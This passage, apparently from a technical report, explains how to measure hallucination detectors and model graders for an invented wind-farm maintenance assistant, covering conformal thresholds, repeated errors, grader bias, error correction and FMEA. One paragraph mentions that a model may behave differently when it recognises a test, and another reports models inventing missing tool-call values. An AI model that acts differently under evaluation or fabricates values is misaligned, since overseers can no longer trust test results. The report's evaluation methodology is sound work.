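specificity = other answers released / all other answers

Suppose the wind farm's detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In an invented year of 10,000 answers, 200 of them dangerous, the results are:

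| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Released | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The technicians receive 40 dangerous answers instead of 200, and the share of released answers that are dangerous (the selective risk) falls from 2% to 0.45%. But the detector also raises 980 false alarms. Only 14% of its alarms are correct, and people tend to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

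A second detector might flag every dangerous answer but have a specificity of only 70%. It would then raise 2,940 false alarms, three times as many as the first. Yet if both detectors give only yes-or-no verdicts, both have an AUC of 0.85. Which is better depends on how serious the consequences of withholding an answer are, which the AUC does not measure.

Alarms also become less likely to be correct as the component improves. If only 0.2% of answers were dangerous, the first detector would catch 16 of the 20 dangerous answers and raise 998 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 60 would be correct.

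### Sensitivity and diagnostic coverage

Functional safety has a similar measure, called diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect / rate of all dangerous failures

A designer could fit a second switch to the cover of the machine with the rotating blade and have the controller compare the two switches. If the comparison detects nine in ten of the dangerous failures, the coverage is 90%. A detector's sensitivity of 80% looks like a coverage of 80%. Both measures matter only if the system responds safely to a detection.

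The analogy also fails on timing. A controller may detect a stuck switch hours before anyone lifts the cover, and the machine can stay off until a mechanic replaces the switch. A hallucination detector checks an answer that a technician is already waiting for, so it has to finish before the technician reads the answer.

The numbers also come from different kinds of evidence. Engineers can list the ways a switch fails, look up how often each happens and work out which ones a test reveals. Nobody has such a list for a language model's wrong answers, so a detector's sensitivity has to be estimated from a labelled sample.

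The most serious difference is that SelfCheckGPT can fail for the same reason as the model it checks, whereas a well-designed second switch does not stick just because the first one has. SelfCheckGPT draws its evidence from the model that produced the answer, so one misconception can cause both the error and the agreement among sampled answers that hides it. An average sensitivity of 80% might mean that it catches every error on most questions and none on a few, however often a technician asks them. For these reasons, an assessor should not enter 80% as the diagnostic coverage in a hardware reliability formula.

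### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. One simple version limits the share of dangerous answers that the detector misses. The engineers collect n dangerous answers that played no part in building the detector, and rank them by risk score. If they can tolerate a miss rate of α, they calculate

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, flagging every answer that reaches it. With 99 dangerous answers and α = 20%, k is 20, so the threshold is the 20th lowest score.

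If the next dangerous answer comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks in the lowest 20, so the chance of a miss is at most 20%. This holds for any model and any score. DNV mentions a conformal technique that needs only black-box access and scores outputs by how often similar ones recur and how close they are in meaning.

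The guarantee has three weaknesses. It does not limit false alarms, so a detector with random scores can meet it by flagging about 80% of all answers. It holds only on average over many possible sets of 99 answers, so with one particular set the true miss rate could easily be 24%. It also covers all dangerous answers together, so the detector might miss 10% of wrong torques and half of wrong isolation steps.

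Strict limits require a lot of data. For a limit of 1%, the engineers need at least 99 dangerous answers. With fewer than that, k is zero and the method has to flag everything. If 2% of answers are dangerous, they would have to check about 4,950 answers to find 99.

The proof also requires the held-out and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities, so only chance decided which cases were held out. Random samples from one stable stream of questions meet this condition. It fails if the wind farm buys a new type of turbine, if the supplier updates the model, or if engineers write the held-out questions in full sentences but technicians type fragments. The promised limit then does not apply, even though the threshold stays the same and the software reports no fault. The engineers would notice only if they kept labelling samples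 of recent answers.

### Early trials on roads and wind turbines

In 2024, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 1,840 street images from the United States and Sweden. GPT-4o and LLaVA, an open model, described each image five times in sentences such as "There are cyclists". GPT-4o or Llama 3 then checked the first description against the other four, and the researchers compared the results with human labels.

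With Llama 3 as the checker, the method flagged none of the descriptions that contained a hallucinated road user. With GPT-4o as the checker, it flagged 29.9% of LLaVA's hallucinated descriptions and 20% of LLaVA's correct ones. For GPT-4o's own descriptions, the rates were 8.5% and 6%, so in both cases the flags were only slightly better than random. The study counts a correct description as the positive class, so it reports the sensitivity to hallucinations as "specificity".

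Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that the method can filter out hallucinations but misses some. That conclusion is too favorable to the whole-description alarms, but deleting individual sentences with little support worked better. With GPT-4o checking LLaVA, it raised the share of correct descriptions among those that passed from 87.6% to 92.9%. But deleting sentences cannot add a cyclist that a description left out, and roughly a quarter of the original descriptions omitted some type of road user.

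The same team's *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4V and LLaVA a simpler question, whether a region of a street image contained a person. The researchers repeated the question three times for each of 1,868 regions and took the majority answer. Voting reduced GPT-4V's false sightings, but on the American images it also lowered the share of pedestrians found, from 98.6% to 98.3% for GPT-4V and from 38.3% to 32.8% for LLaVA.

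The counts show why voting helped so little with missed pedestrians. GPT-4V's majority answer was wrong for 16 of the 427 regions with a pedestrian, and in ten of those 16 it had answered "no" all three times. An alarm triggered by disagreement among the three answers would have caught at most six of these misses. For LLaVA, such an alarm would have caught 175 of 294 misses, but it would have sounded for about two-thirds of all regions.

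The team also tried using earlier video frames. One rule changed a "no" to "yes" if the two previous frames had shown a pedestrian. It raised the share of pedestrians that LLaVA found in the American images to 49.8%, but it also raised the score of randomly generated answers from 45.6% to 59.4%. Much of LLaVA's gain may therefore have come from adding more "yes" answers. A more promising check treated a reported pedestrian as suspect if none had appeared in the same or a neighbouring region in the two previous frames. This check relies on how people move rather than on the model's consistency. With GPT-4V, it kept 96.4% of pedestrians but left many false sightings.

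The published system most similar to the invented wind farm is SafeLLM, a proposed assistant that recommends repairs for offshore turbines. *SAFELLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) describes two checks on its output. The first converts each sentence of advice into numbers that represent its meaning, and raises an alarm if that meaning is too close to an entry in a dictionary of unsafe advice. The second generates several responses and flags any that differ too much from the rest.

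Real maintenance records were of little use for testing because they contained notes such as "Work in A4", so the researchers had ChatGPT write safe and unsafe sentences in ten categories. They compared two measures of closeness, cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance. Depending on the category, cosine similarity classified 62.5% to 92.5% of sentences correctly, and Wasserstein distance classified 50% to 85% correctly. Cosine similarity was more accurate in seven of the ten categories, but Wasserstein distance had the higher average AUC, 0.78 against 0.725.

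Walker and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose each threshold for its accuracy on the same sentences they used to report results, which makes the figures higher than they would be on new sentences. The sentences were also easier to classify than the errors that matter most at the wind farm. "No fall protection measures should be required" is obviously dangerous, while "tighten to 540" differs from correct advice only in its number. They did not run a comparable test of the hallucination check and gave only one example, in which it picked out one odd sentence among ten.

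### Re-testing the detectors

Later research has lowered many published scores, often by correcting the test. *The Illusion of Progress* re-evaluated detectors using labels from a language-model judge instead of word-overlap labels. For a Mistral model on questions from Google searches, the AUC of a token-probability detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. On a Llama model, the changes were smaller and some scores rose. The study also found that answer length often predicted errors as well as the sophisticated detectors did. A detector that has mostly learned to flag long answers would be of little use for isolation procedures, which have to be long.

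Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different flaw in four of the six test collections they examined, where the prompt itself contained the correct and hallucinated answers. A program that only compared texts, with no access to the model, scored an AUC of 0.98 on one of them. The researchers then tested 22 methods, using the other two collections to see how well the methods worked when a model wrote its answers freely.

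On the first of these, HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled answers averaged about 0.88 across twelve models, while methods that need no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents as the wind farm's assistant does, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The held-out part of RAGTruth contains only about 100 answers, so the test could have missed a weak effect. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth unsolved for detectors that read a model's internal states, but this does not show how well comparing answers directly with the documents would work.

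Even a good probe may not work on new kinds of questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed near chance outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. A supplier's probe that works on trivia therefore needs to be tested again on turbine questions.

### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they warn that it does not address errors a model makes consistently. Such errors seem likely at the wind farm, because if the search returns an outdated page, all ten samples may copy the same withdrawn torque value.

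*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and errors that vary between samples. It counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate the wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones, which sometimes varied a little.

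Much of this collapse follows from the definition, because agreement among samples is used both to select the errors and to score them. Darshan and colleagues found a similar gap in four models and point out this circularity in their own results. They kept the two groups of errors fixed and scored them with measures that did not reuse the grouping calculation, such as differences in wording across whole responses. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

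Detectors that do not rely on agreement also do worse on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues tested probes on the kind of questions the probes were trained on, they scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied. One explanation, from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and a model can recall a falsehood in the same way as a truth.

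A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model's hidden states, which raised the scores on these errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made such errors, although other pairs of models may share more errors.

Detectors that use semantic entropy can also miss false claims that follow other false claims in a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that, in long answers by Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. There were almost four times as many of these later claims as first ones. If the detector flags step two of an isolation procedure, the software should therefore withhold the remaining steps as well,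 even if their scores look safe.

Darshan and colleagues found that 16% to 77% of errors were mostly repeated, depending on the model and the questions. They tested small models, so a team cannot assume the same range for its own. But Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

An update can therefore improve a component while making its detector less sensitive. Suppose that 160 of the wind farm's 200 dangerous answers vary between samples and 40 repeat, and that the detector catches 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. It catches 144 + 16 = 160 of the 200, which is the 80% sensitivity used above. If a new model halves the number of varying dangerous answers and the 40 repeated ones remain, the detector catches 72 + 16 = 88 of 120. Its sensitivity has fallen to 73%, and the assistant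 will give 24 of the 32 missed answers again whenever a technician asks the same question.

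## Choosing test cases, reference answers and graders

The wind farm's detector caught 80% of dangerous answers before the update and 73% after it. To measure these figures, someone has to choose the questions, write the reference answers and decide which replies are wrong. Each choice can change the result by more than switching models would.

### Sampling questions from real use

A test predicts failures in service only if its questions resemble the ones that technicians ask. The best source is the log of past questions, copied without correcting typing errors, expanding abbreviations or filling in missing bolt numbers. But logs have gaps. If the wind farm has only had a search box until now, technicians may ask an assistant harder questions than they typed into the box. The log also omits questions they ask colleagues by radio, and a log from the summer contains few questions about ice.

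A simple random sample from the log wastes effort on safe questions. Suppose that 7,000 of the year's 10,000 questions are about forms, diagrams and the like, 2,500 are about torques and limits, and 500 are about isolation. (All the wind farm's figures in this section are invented.) A random sample of 600 would contain only about 30 isolation questions. The engineers can instead draw 200 questions of each kind at random and weight each kind's failure rate by its share of real use:

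overall rate = Σ (share of real use × failure rate in the test)

| Kind of question | Share of real use | Dangerous answers in the test | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms, diagrams and so on | 70% | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Torques and limits | 25% | 12 of 200 (6%) | 1.5% |
| Isolation | 5% | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 32 of 600 | 2.0% |

Without the weights, the result would be 32/600, or 5.3%, which would apply to a wind farm where a third of questions are about isolation.

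Weighting is risky when few test questions cover a common kind of question. If the engineers had tested only 20 questions about forms and one answer had been dangerous, that answer would have added 70% × 1/20 = 3.5 percentage points to the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with more elaborate methods, which make a model fail more often and then reweight the results to correct for this. On generated code, some of these estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because they depended on a single rare failure. But direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for most of the models and tasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

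### Reference answers and the people who write them

Norman, Rivera and Hughes say they learned "the hard way" that a test needs experts from the beginning. Their case study in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* used 64 questions about political procedures, such as whether voters in Arizona need ID, and about medical diagnoses. A political consultant helped write the political questions and answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public material, and a physician supplied only the diagnoses. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and an automatic evaluator gave each human and generated answer twelve scores, including a total hallucination score.

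On politics, the consultant's answers scored 9.2 and the model's 11.0, where a higher score suggests more hallucination. On medicine, the physician's answers scored considerably higher than the model's, although they were meant to serve as the ground truth. The total score rose mainly with the density of factual claims, and the physician's answers contained many. He also got no credit for evidence, because doctors do not cite sources when they talk to patients. When asked which source he would cite if he had to, he named medical school.

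This is weak evidence about when experts should join, because each field had only one expert and the evaluator might have misjudged the physician even if the physician had written the questions. It does suggest an easy check. Before grading the assistant, the wind farm's engineers can put their own experts' answers through the same grading process. If a senior technician's correct isolation procedure counts as hallucinated because it lacks a page number, the grading is wrong.

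Reference answers can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that model graders tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference, and that graders with only a reference mark down correct answers that it omits. The reference for a torque value should therefore include the acceptable units, the tolerance and the manual revision.

### Wording, false premises and test conditions

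A model's accuracy can depend on how the user phrases a question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One experiment presented false or controversial claims in an unsure tone ("Could it be true that..."), a confident one or a very confident one ("I firmly believe that..."). Confident phrasing reduced the models' accuracy in rejecting the claims by up to 15%, and the effect was statistically significant for 10 of the 17.

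In another experiment, the models answered questions based on satirical news, with or without an instruction to be brief. The instruction lowered their scores by up to 20%, and the drop was significant for 11 models. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room to explain why a premise is false.

The models also had to call software functions using values from a user's request. Accuracy fell most when the request lacked a required value, because the models tended to invent it instead of withholding the call. The automatic check accepted any number within 5% of the reference, a tolerance that would be unsafe elsewhere. For example, it would have passed a torque of 470 newton-metres when the manual specifies 450.

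The models *Phare* tested are now old, and it left out reasoning models, so the percentages may no longer hold. But all three situations would arise at the wind farm. A small tablet screen is a good reason to ask for short answers, technicians leave out bolt numbers, and some will type "limit's still 18 metres a second, right?" when it isn't. The test should include such questions in about the same proportion as they appear in the log.

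Some tests plant errors in the questions. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, and 45 of the questions named something that does not exist. These questions are easier to grade because any substantive detail about a non-existent thing is unsupported. The wind farm's engineers could similarly ask for the torque of a bolt that the turbine doesn't have.

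A test with planted errors measures how often a model fails when a question contains an error, not how often it fails in normal use. Omar and colleagues (2025) found language models "highly vulnerable" to planted errors in clinical decision support. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes their test as one that does not mimic real practice, because it misrepresents facts on purpose. To estimate the failure rate in normal use from such a result, the engineers need to know how often real questions contain similar errors. If 2% of technicians' questions name a non-existent part and the assistant invents a torque value for half of them, these questions add one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

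The choice of benchmark can matter even more than the wording. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for 15 models on Vectara's summarisation test, and 22% to 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience. Newer models have since scored well below 22% on AA-Omniscience. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82% on AA-Omniscience, while an experimental version of it scored 5.3% on Vectara's test. Only Vectara's test supplies a source text, and the two rates have different denominators. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

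The chapter's highlights show how easily such figures get mixed up. They give the range of 22% to 94% for "a new accuracy benchmark", and the next sentence reports a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2% to 64.4%. That fall comes from a different benchmark, KaBLE, which tests whether models can distinguish knowledge from belief. The higher score was for true beliefs, and the lower was for false beliefs that the user stated in the first person. Wording affected the results here too, since newer models averaged 95% when the false belief was someone else's and 62.6% when it was the user's.

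Results also depend on what the model receives along with the question. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, researchers used GPT-5 to extract procedure codes from reports of brain-tumour operations. They counted 105 hallucinations with one set-up and 2 with another that supplied different context. The wind farm's engineers therefore have to test with the prompt, retrieval software and settings that the technicians will use.

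### Repeated runs, leaked questions and recognisable tests

The engineers should ask each question several times and keep the results for each question, because asking it only once doesn't show whether an error is intermittent or happens every time.

Ten runs of 200 questions are not 2,000 independent trials. If the model always fails the same four questions, the extra runs add almost no information about how often it would fail new ones. Engineers who estimate the uncertainty by resampling should therefore resample whole questions, keeping all the runs of each question together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviewers' comments on scientific papers, similarly resamples whole papers instead of pairs of comments.

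Graders' results also vary between runs. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested eight systems on questions about the EU's AI Act, ran its model grader three times on each answer and reported the spread.

If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may answer them correctly from memory. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) list this contamination, wrong labels and over-optimisation as reasons why public test scores can mislead. Over-optimisation can occur without a leak. Norman, Rivera and Hughes describe a research team that submitted 200 models to an image-recognition contest's scoring set in 2015, more than all the other entrants combined.

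The wind farm's engineers would make the same mistake if they adjusted the prompt until the assistant passed all 600 questions. They should adjust it on one set of questions and keep another set unseen until the final test. If they rent the model, every test run sends the questions to the supplier, so the contract should forbid training on them. Training on the turbine manual does no harm, provided that the training data doesn't also include the test.

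A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Neat phrasing or a question about a bolt that could not exist may reveal the test, and the model might then decline to answer more often than it would in service. To check, the engineers can send test questions formatted like ordinary tablet traffic and compare the failure rate with the formal test's. If the rates clearly differ, the formal test is a poor guide to real use, whatever the reason.

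### Disagreement among experts

In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts rated the model's treatment recommendations. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid every six months for three years, a schedule that doctors use for osteoporosis but that is not recognised in oncology. All four experts considered this wrong, but three called it incorrect and one called it a hallucination. The hallucination rate therefore depends on which expert rates the answers. Asking experts to judge, under written rules, whether an answer is a dangerous failure avoids much of this disagreement.

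At the wind farm, two engineers could label each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. When failures are rare, the percentage on which the two agree is a poor measure of consistency. Suppose each marks 20 of 1,000 answers as dangerous, but only 10 of these are the same answers. They agree on 98% of the answers overall, yet each rejects half of the other's dangerous ones. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

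κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.1%, so κ = 0.49. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Biases of model graders

Expert time is expensive, so most large tests use a model as the grader. Some model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports this result for five experts, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.84.

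*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, reports worse agreement between its grader and people. On correctness, the GPT-5.4 grader reached a kappa of only 0.14, and its marks were too high, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against 1.24 from people. On whether the documents supported an answer, the averages were almost equal (1.67 and 1.63), but kappa was still only 0.40 because the grader and the people disagreed about many individual answers.

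Graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, a model grader marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers as wrong, while human graders marked 28.0% as wrong. The model grader could fail an answer that was consistent with the facts but left out details.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine of the many biases behind such errors, including preferences based on an answer's position, length or appeal to authority, and a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is right. Position matters only when a grader compares answers side by side. For the wind farm, authority is probably the greater worry, because a wrong torque value looks more credible after the words "according to section 7.3".

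Graders' biases differ between models. Most of the graders in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Graders also varied in their preference for models from their own family. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), graders that also read images tended to give their own outputs higher marks. A team should therefore avoid grading a component with the same model it runs on.

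A vote among several graders can correct errors that differ between them but not errors they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had models and people rate how verbose answers were. The models' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the answers' length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Pooling more models with this tendency would not remove it. A vote also fails when every grader rejects a correct answer because the reference omits it.

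### Correcting for grader error

If a team knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the overall rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Sensitivity and specificity have the same meaning for a grader as for a detector. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

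flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for it gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is what this report calls specificity.

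In the statute test, 28.0% of answers were wrong and 72.0% were correct. The grader flagged wrong answers amounting to 27.1% of the total, a sensitivity of 96.8%, and passed correct answers amounting to 61.2%, a specificity of 85%. Correcting the flagged rate of 37.9% for the grader's errors gives 28.0%. This necessarily matches the actual rate because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same answers.

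Now suppose the wind farm's grader flags 5% of answers as dangerous and has a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04 / 0.79 | 5.1% |
| 97% | 0.02 / 0.77 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0 / 0.75 | 0% |
| 94% | −0.01 / 0.74 | Below zero |

If the grader's specificity is 97%, about 260 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous. The grader flags 208 of them and raises 292 false alarms, for a total of 500 flags. If its specificity is 95%, we would expect 500 flags, all false alarms, even from an assistant that never gives a dangerous answer. The true rate cannot be negative, so a negative result means that chance or a wrong estimate of the grader's errors has affected the calculation.

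The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. If the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true dangerous rate is below 13% and too low when it is above that.

### Why the correction struggles with rare failures

Lowering the estimate of a grader's specificity by two percentage points can reduce the corrected dangerous rate from 2.6% to zero, and few teams know their grader's specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the correction with a specificity of 91/94 and a sensitivity of 61/70, both estimated from labelled examples. If a grader with these error rates flagged 5% of the wind farm's answers, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. One more false alarm among the 94 examples would lower it to 0.9%, and one fewer would raise it to 3.4%.

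The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues derive includes this uncertainty. In their formula, the labelled correct answers matter most when nearly all answers are correct. A team studying rare failures should therefore spend much of its labelling effort on correct answers, which it needs to estimate the grader's false alarm rate.

A quick spot check is not enough to validate a grader. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, a human reviewer agreed with the grader in all 50 sampled cases, but a grader that is wrong 3% of the time would pass such a check about one time in five. Le Jeune and colleagues found that people agreed with their graders on about 95% to 98% of answers, in samples split evenly between passes and failures. In a test where only 2% of answers are dangerous, a grader that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers would raise more false alarms than there are real failures.

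Feng and colleagues face the problem directly by testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit on true failures into a limit on flags:

limit on flags = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × limit on failures

With the wind farm's grader, an assistant exactly at the 1% limit would have 3% + 0.77% = 3.77% of its answers flagged. A perfect assistant would have about 3% flagged, a difference of only 0.77 percentage points.

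They then lower the limit on flags to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the engineers have 10,000 graded answers, estimate the specificity from 200 harmless answers and the sensitivity from 50 dangerous ones, and accept a 5% risk of passing an assistant that is exactly at the 1% limit. The limit on flags drops to about 1.8%, so even a perfect assistant would almost certainly fail. The engineers would need roughly 1,600 labelled harmless answers for a perfect assistant to have an even chance of passing. But if experts can label 1,600 randomly chosen answers, the engineers can test the 1% limit directly, without the grader. Feng and colleagues prove that a grader improves on direct testing only if it is accurate enough, and their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

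The grader's error rates may also change with the model it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, for answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, it was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake about elevenfold. In the same case study, using one set of error rates to correct both models' scores ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. The wind farm therefore needs new expert labels after each model update.

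Fiedler finds that another method is steadier with weak graders. It starts with the failure rate in the sample labelled by experts, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the rates at which the grader flags answers in the full test and in that sample. The method still needs expert labels for each model, and a small sample may contain no dangerous answers.

For rare failures, the grader is more useful as a filter. If experts check all 500 flagged answers and confirm that 208 are dangerous, they remove the false alarms, and the grader's specificity affects only how many answers they have to check. Dividing 208 by the sensitivity of 80% gives 260 again, but a true sensitivity of 60% would make the total 347. The experts should therefore also label a random sample of the 9,500 answers that the grader passed. In this example, 52 of those are dangerous, so a sample of 500 would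 contain about three.

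## From a wrong output to harm

The wind farm's assistant gives about 200 dangerous answers a year, 150 of them about torques and limits and 50 about isolation. The wind farm's figures are invented. If 150 were about isolation and 50 about torques and limits, the rate would still be 2%, but the errors would be far more likely to kill someone. A badly tightened bolt may hold until the next inspection, whereas a technician who skips an isolation step may be reaching into a machine that can still move.

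Real errors differ just as much in the harm they can cause. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* compares the models' summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, and nearly 45% of the hallucinations were about which side of the body the vessel was on. Writing "left" instead of "right" changes one word and counts the same in the rate as a wrong procedure time.

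The risk also depends on who reads the output and why. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, points out that an invented drug interaction could change a prescription, while a wrong cognitive score could change the disease stage a doctor assigns. False information carries different risks for a cognitively impaired patient than for a well-informed adult. Only two of the 11 studies counted hallucinations or errors.

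Between a wrong answer and an injury, several other things have to happen:

expected injuries = demands × P(dangerous answer) × P(detector misses it) × P(someone acts on it) × P(the action injures someone)

Each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier steps. For the wind farm, the first three terms give 10,000 × 2% × 20% = 40 dangerous answers a year that reach a technician. A hallucination rate helps estimate only the second term, and the last two depend on people and machinery.

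### Scoring severity, occurrence and detection

The standard method for tracing a failure forward to its consequences is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, called failure modes, with the cause and effect of each. They score every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which engineers use to decide what to fix first.

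*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) adapts FMEA to foundation models. The team, from the chipmaker Nvidia, analysed a self-driving car design that combines two generative models, GAIA-2 and GenAD, to predict what the cameras will see next and plan a path. The models accept text commands but are not language models.

Traditional FMEA uses guidewords such as "missing value" and "incorrect value" to help engineers think of failures. Pitale and colleagues classify hallucination as an incorrect value, which in a car means detecting obstacles or pedestrians that do not exist. They list two causes, limited training data and the model treating an unfamiliar scene as the nearest familiar one. The false detection could trigger an emergency manoeuvre and a severe accident. They give hallucination scores of 9, 6 and 3, for a product of 162.

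| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects, in a version that stores numbers at lower precision | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Hallucinated objects, in the ordinary version | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 54 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Misunderstood text command | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 50 |

The last column may overstate the improvement. In all eight failure modes that Pitale and colleagues analysed, the whole improvement comes from lowering the detection score to 1, the best possible value. The scores are expert judgements, and the paper reports no test of the proposed safeguards. For hallucinated objects, the safeguard is a monitor that estimates the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty-based detectors for language models often miss errors that a model repeats, so a team that copied this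 row for its own component would need measurements before entering a 1. Another safeguard, training the model to cope with lower-precision numbers, should make errors rarer rather than easier to notice, so its effect belongs in the occurrence score.

Pitale and colleagues also explain why FMEA fits these models poorly. The method assumes that parts either work or fail, that engineers can trace each effect to a cause, and that behaviour stays stable over time. Their answer is to look inside the model and analyse its stages separately, which requires access that a company renting a model doesn't have. Such a company can still analyse the parts around the model. Here are three invented rows for the wind farm's assistant:

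| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a withdrawn torque | The search returns an old revision | A bolt loosens or shears | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Leaves out an isolation step | The procedure covers two pages and the search finds one | A technician reaches into a machine that can still move | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
| Names the wrong form | The manuals are silent and the model guesses | Someone fills in the form again | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

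The first two rows have the same product, but most engineers would fix the missing isolation step first. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 5. Multiplying the scores can also give a deadly failure a low product if its occurrence score is low. In the car analysis, the misunderstood command has the highest severity in the table but the lowest product, so engineers should look at every failure with a high severity, whatever its product.

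Measurements can replace some of the guesswork. The dangerous-answer rate for each kind of question is evidence for occurrence, and the detector's sensitivity is evidence for detection if engineers measure it for the specific failure mode.

### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

Judging how severe an error is requires a person who understands the work. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each run on 25 transcripts.

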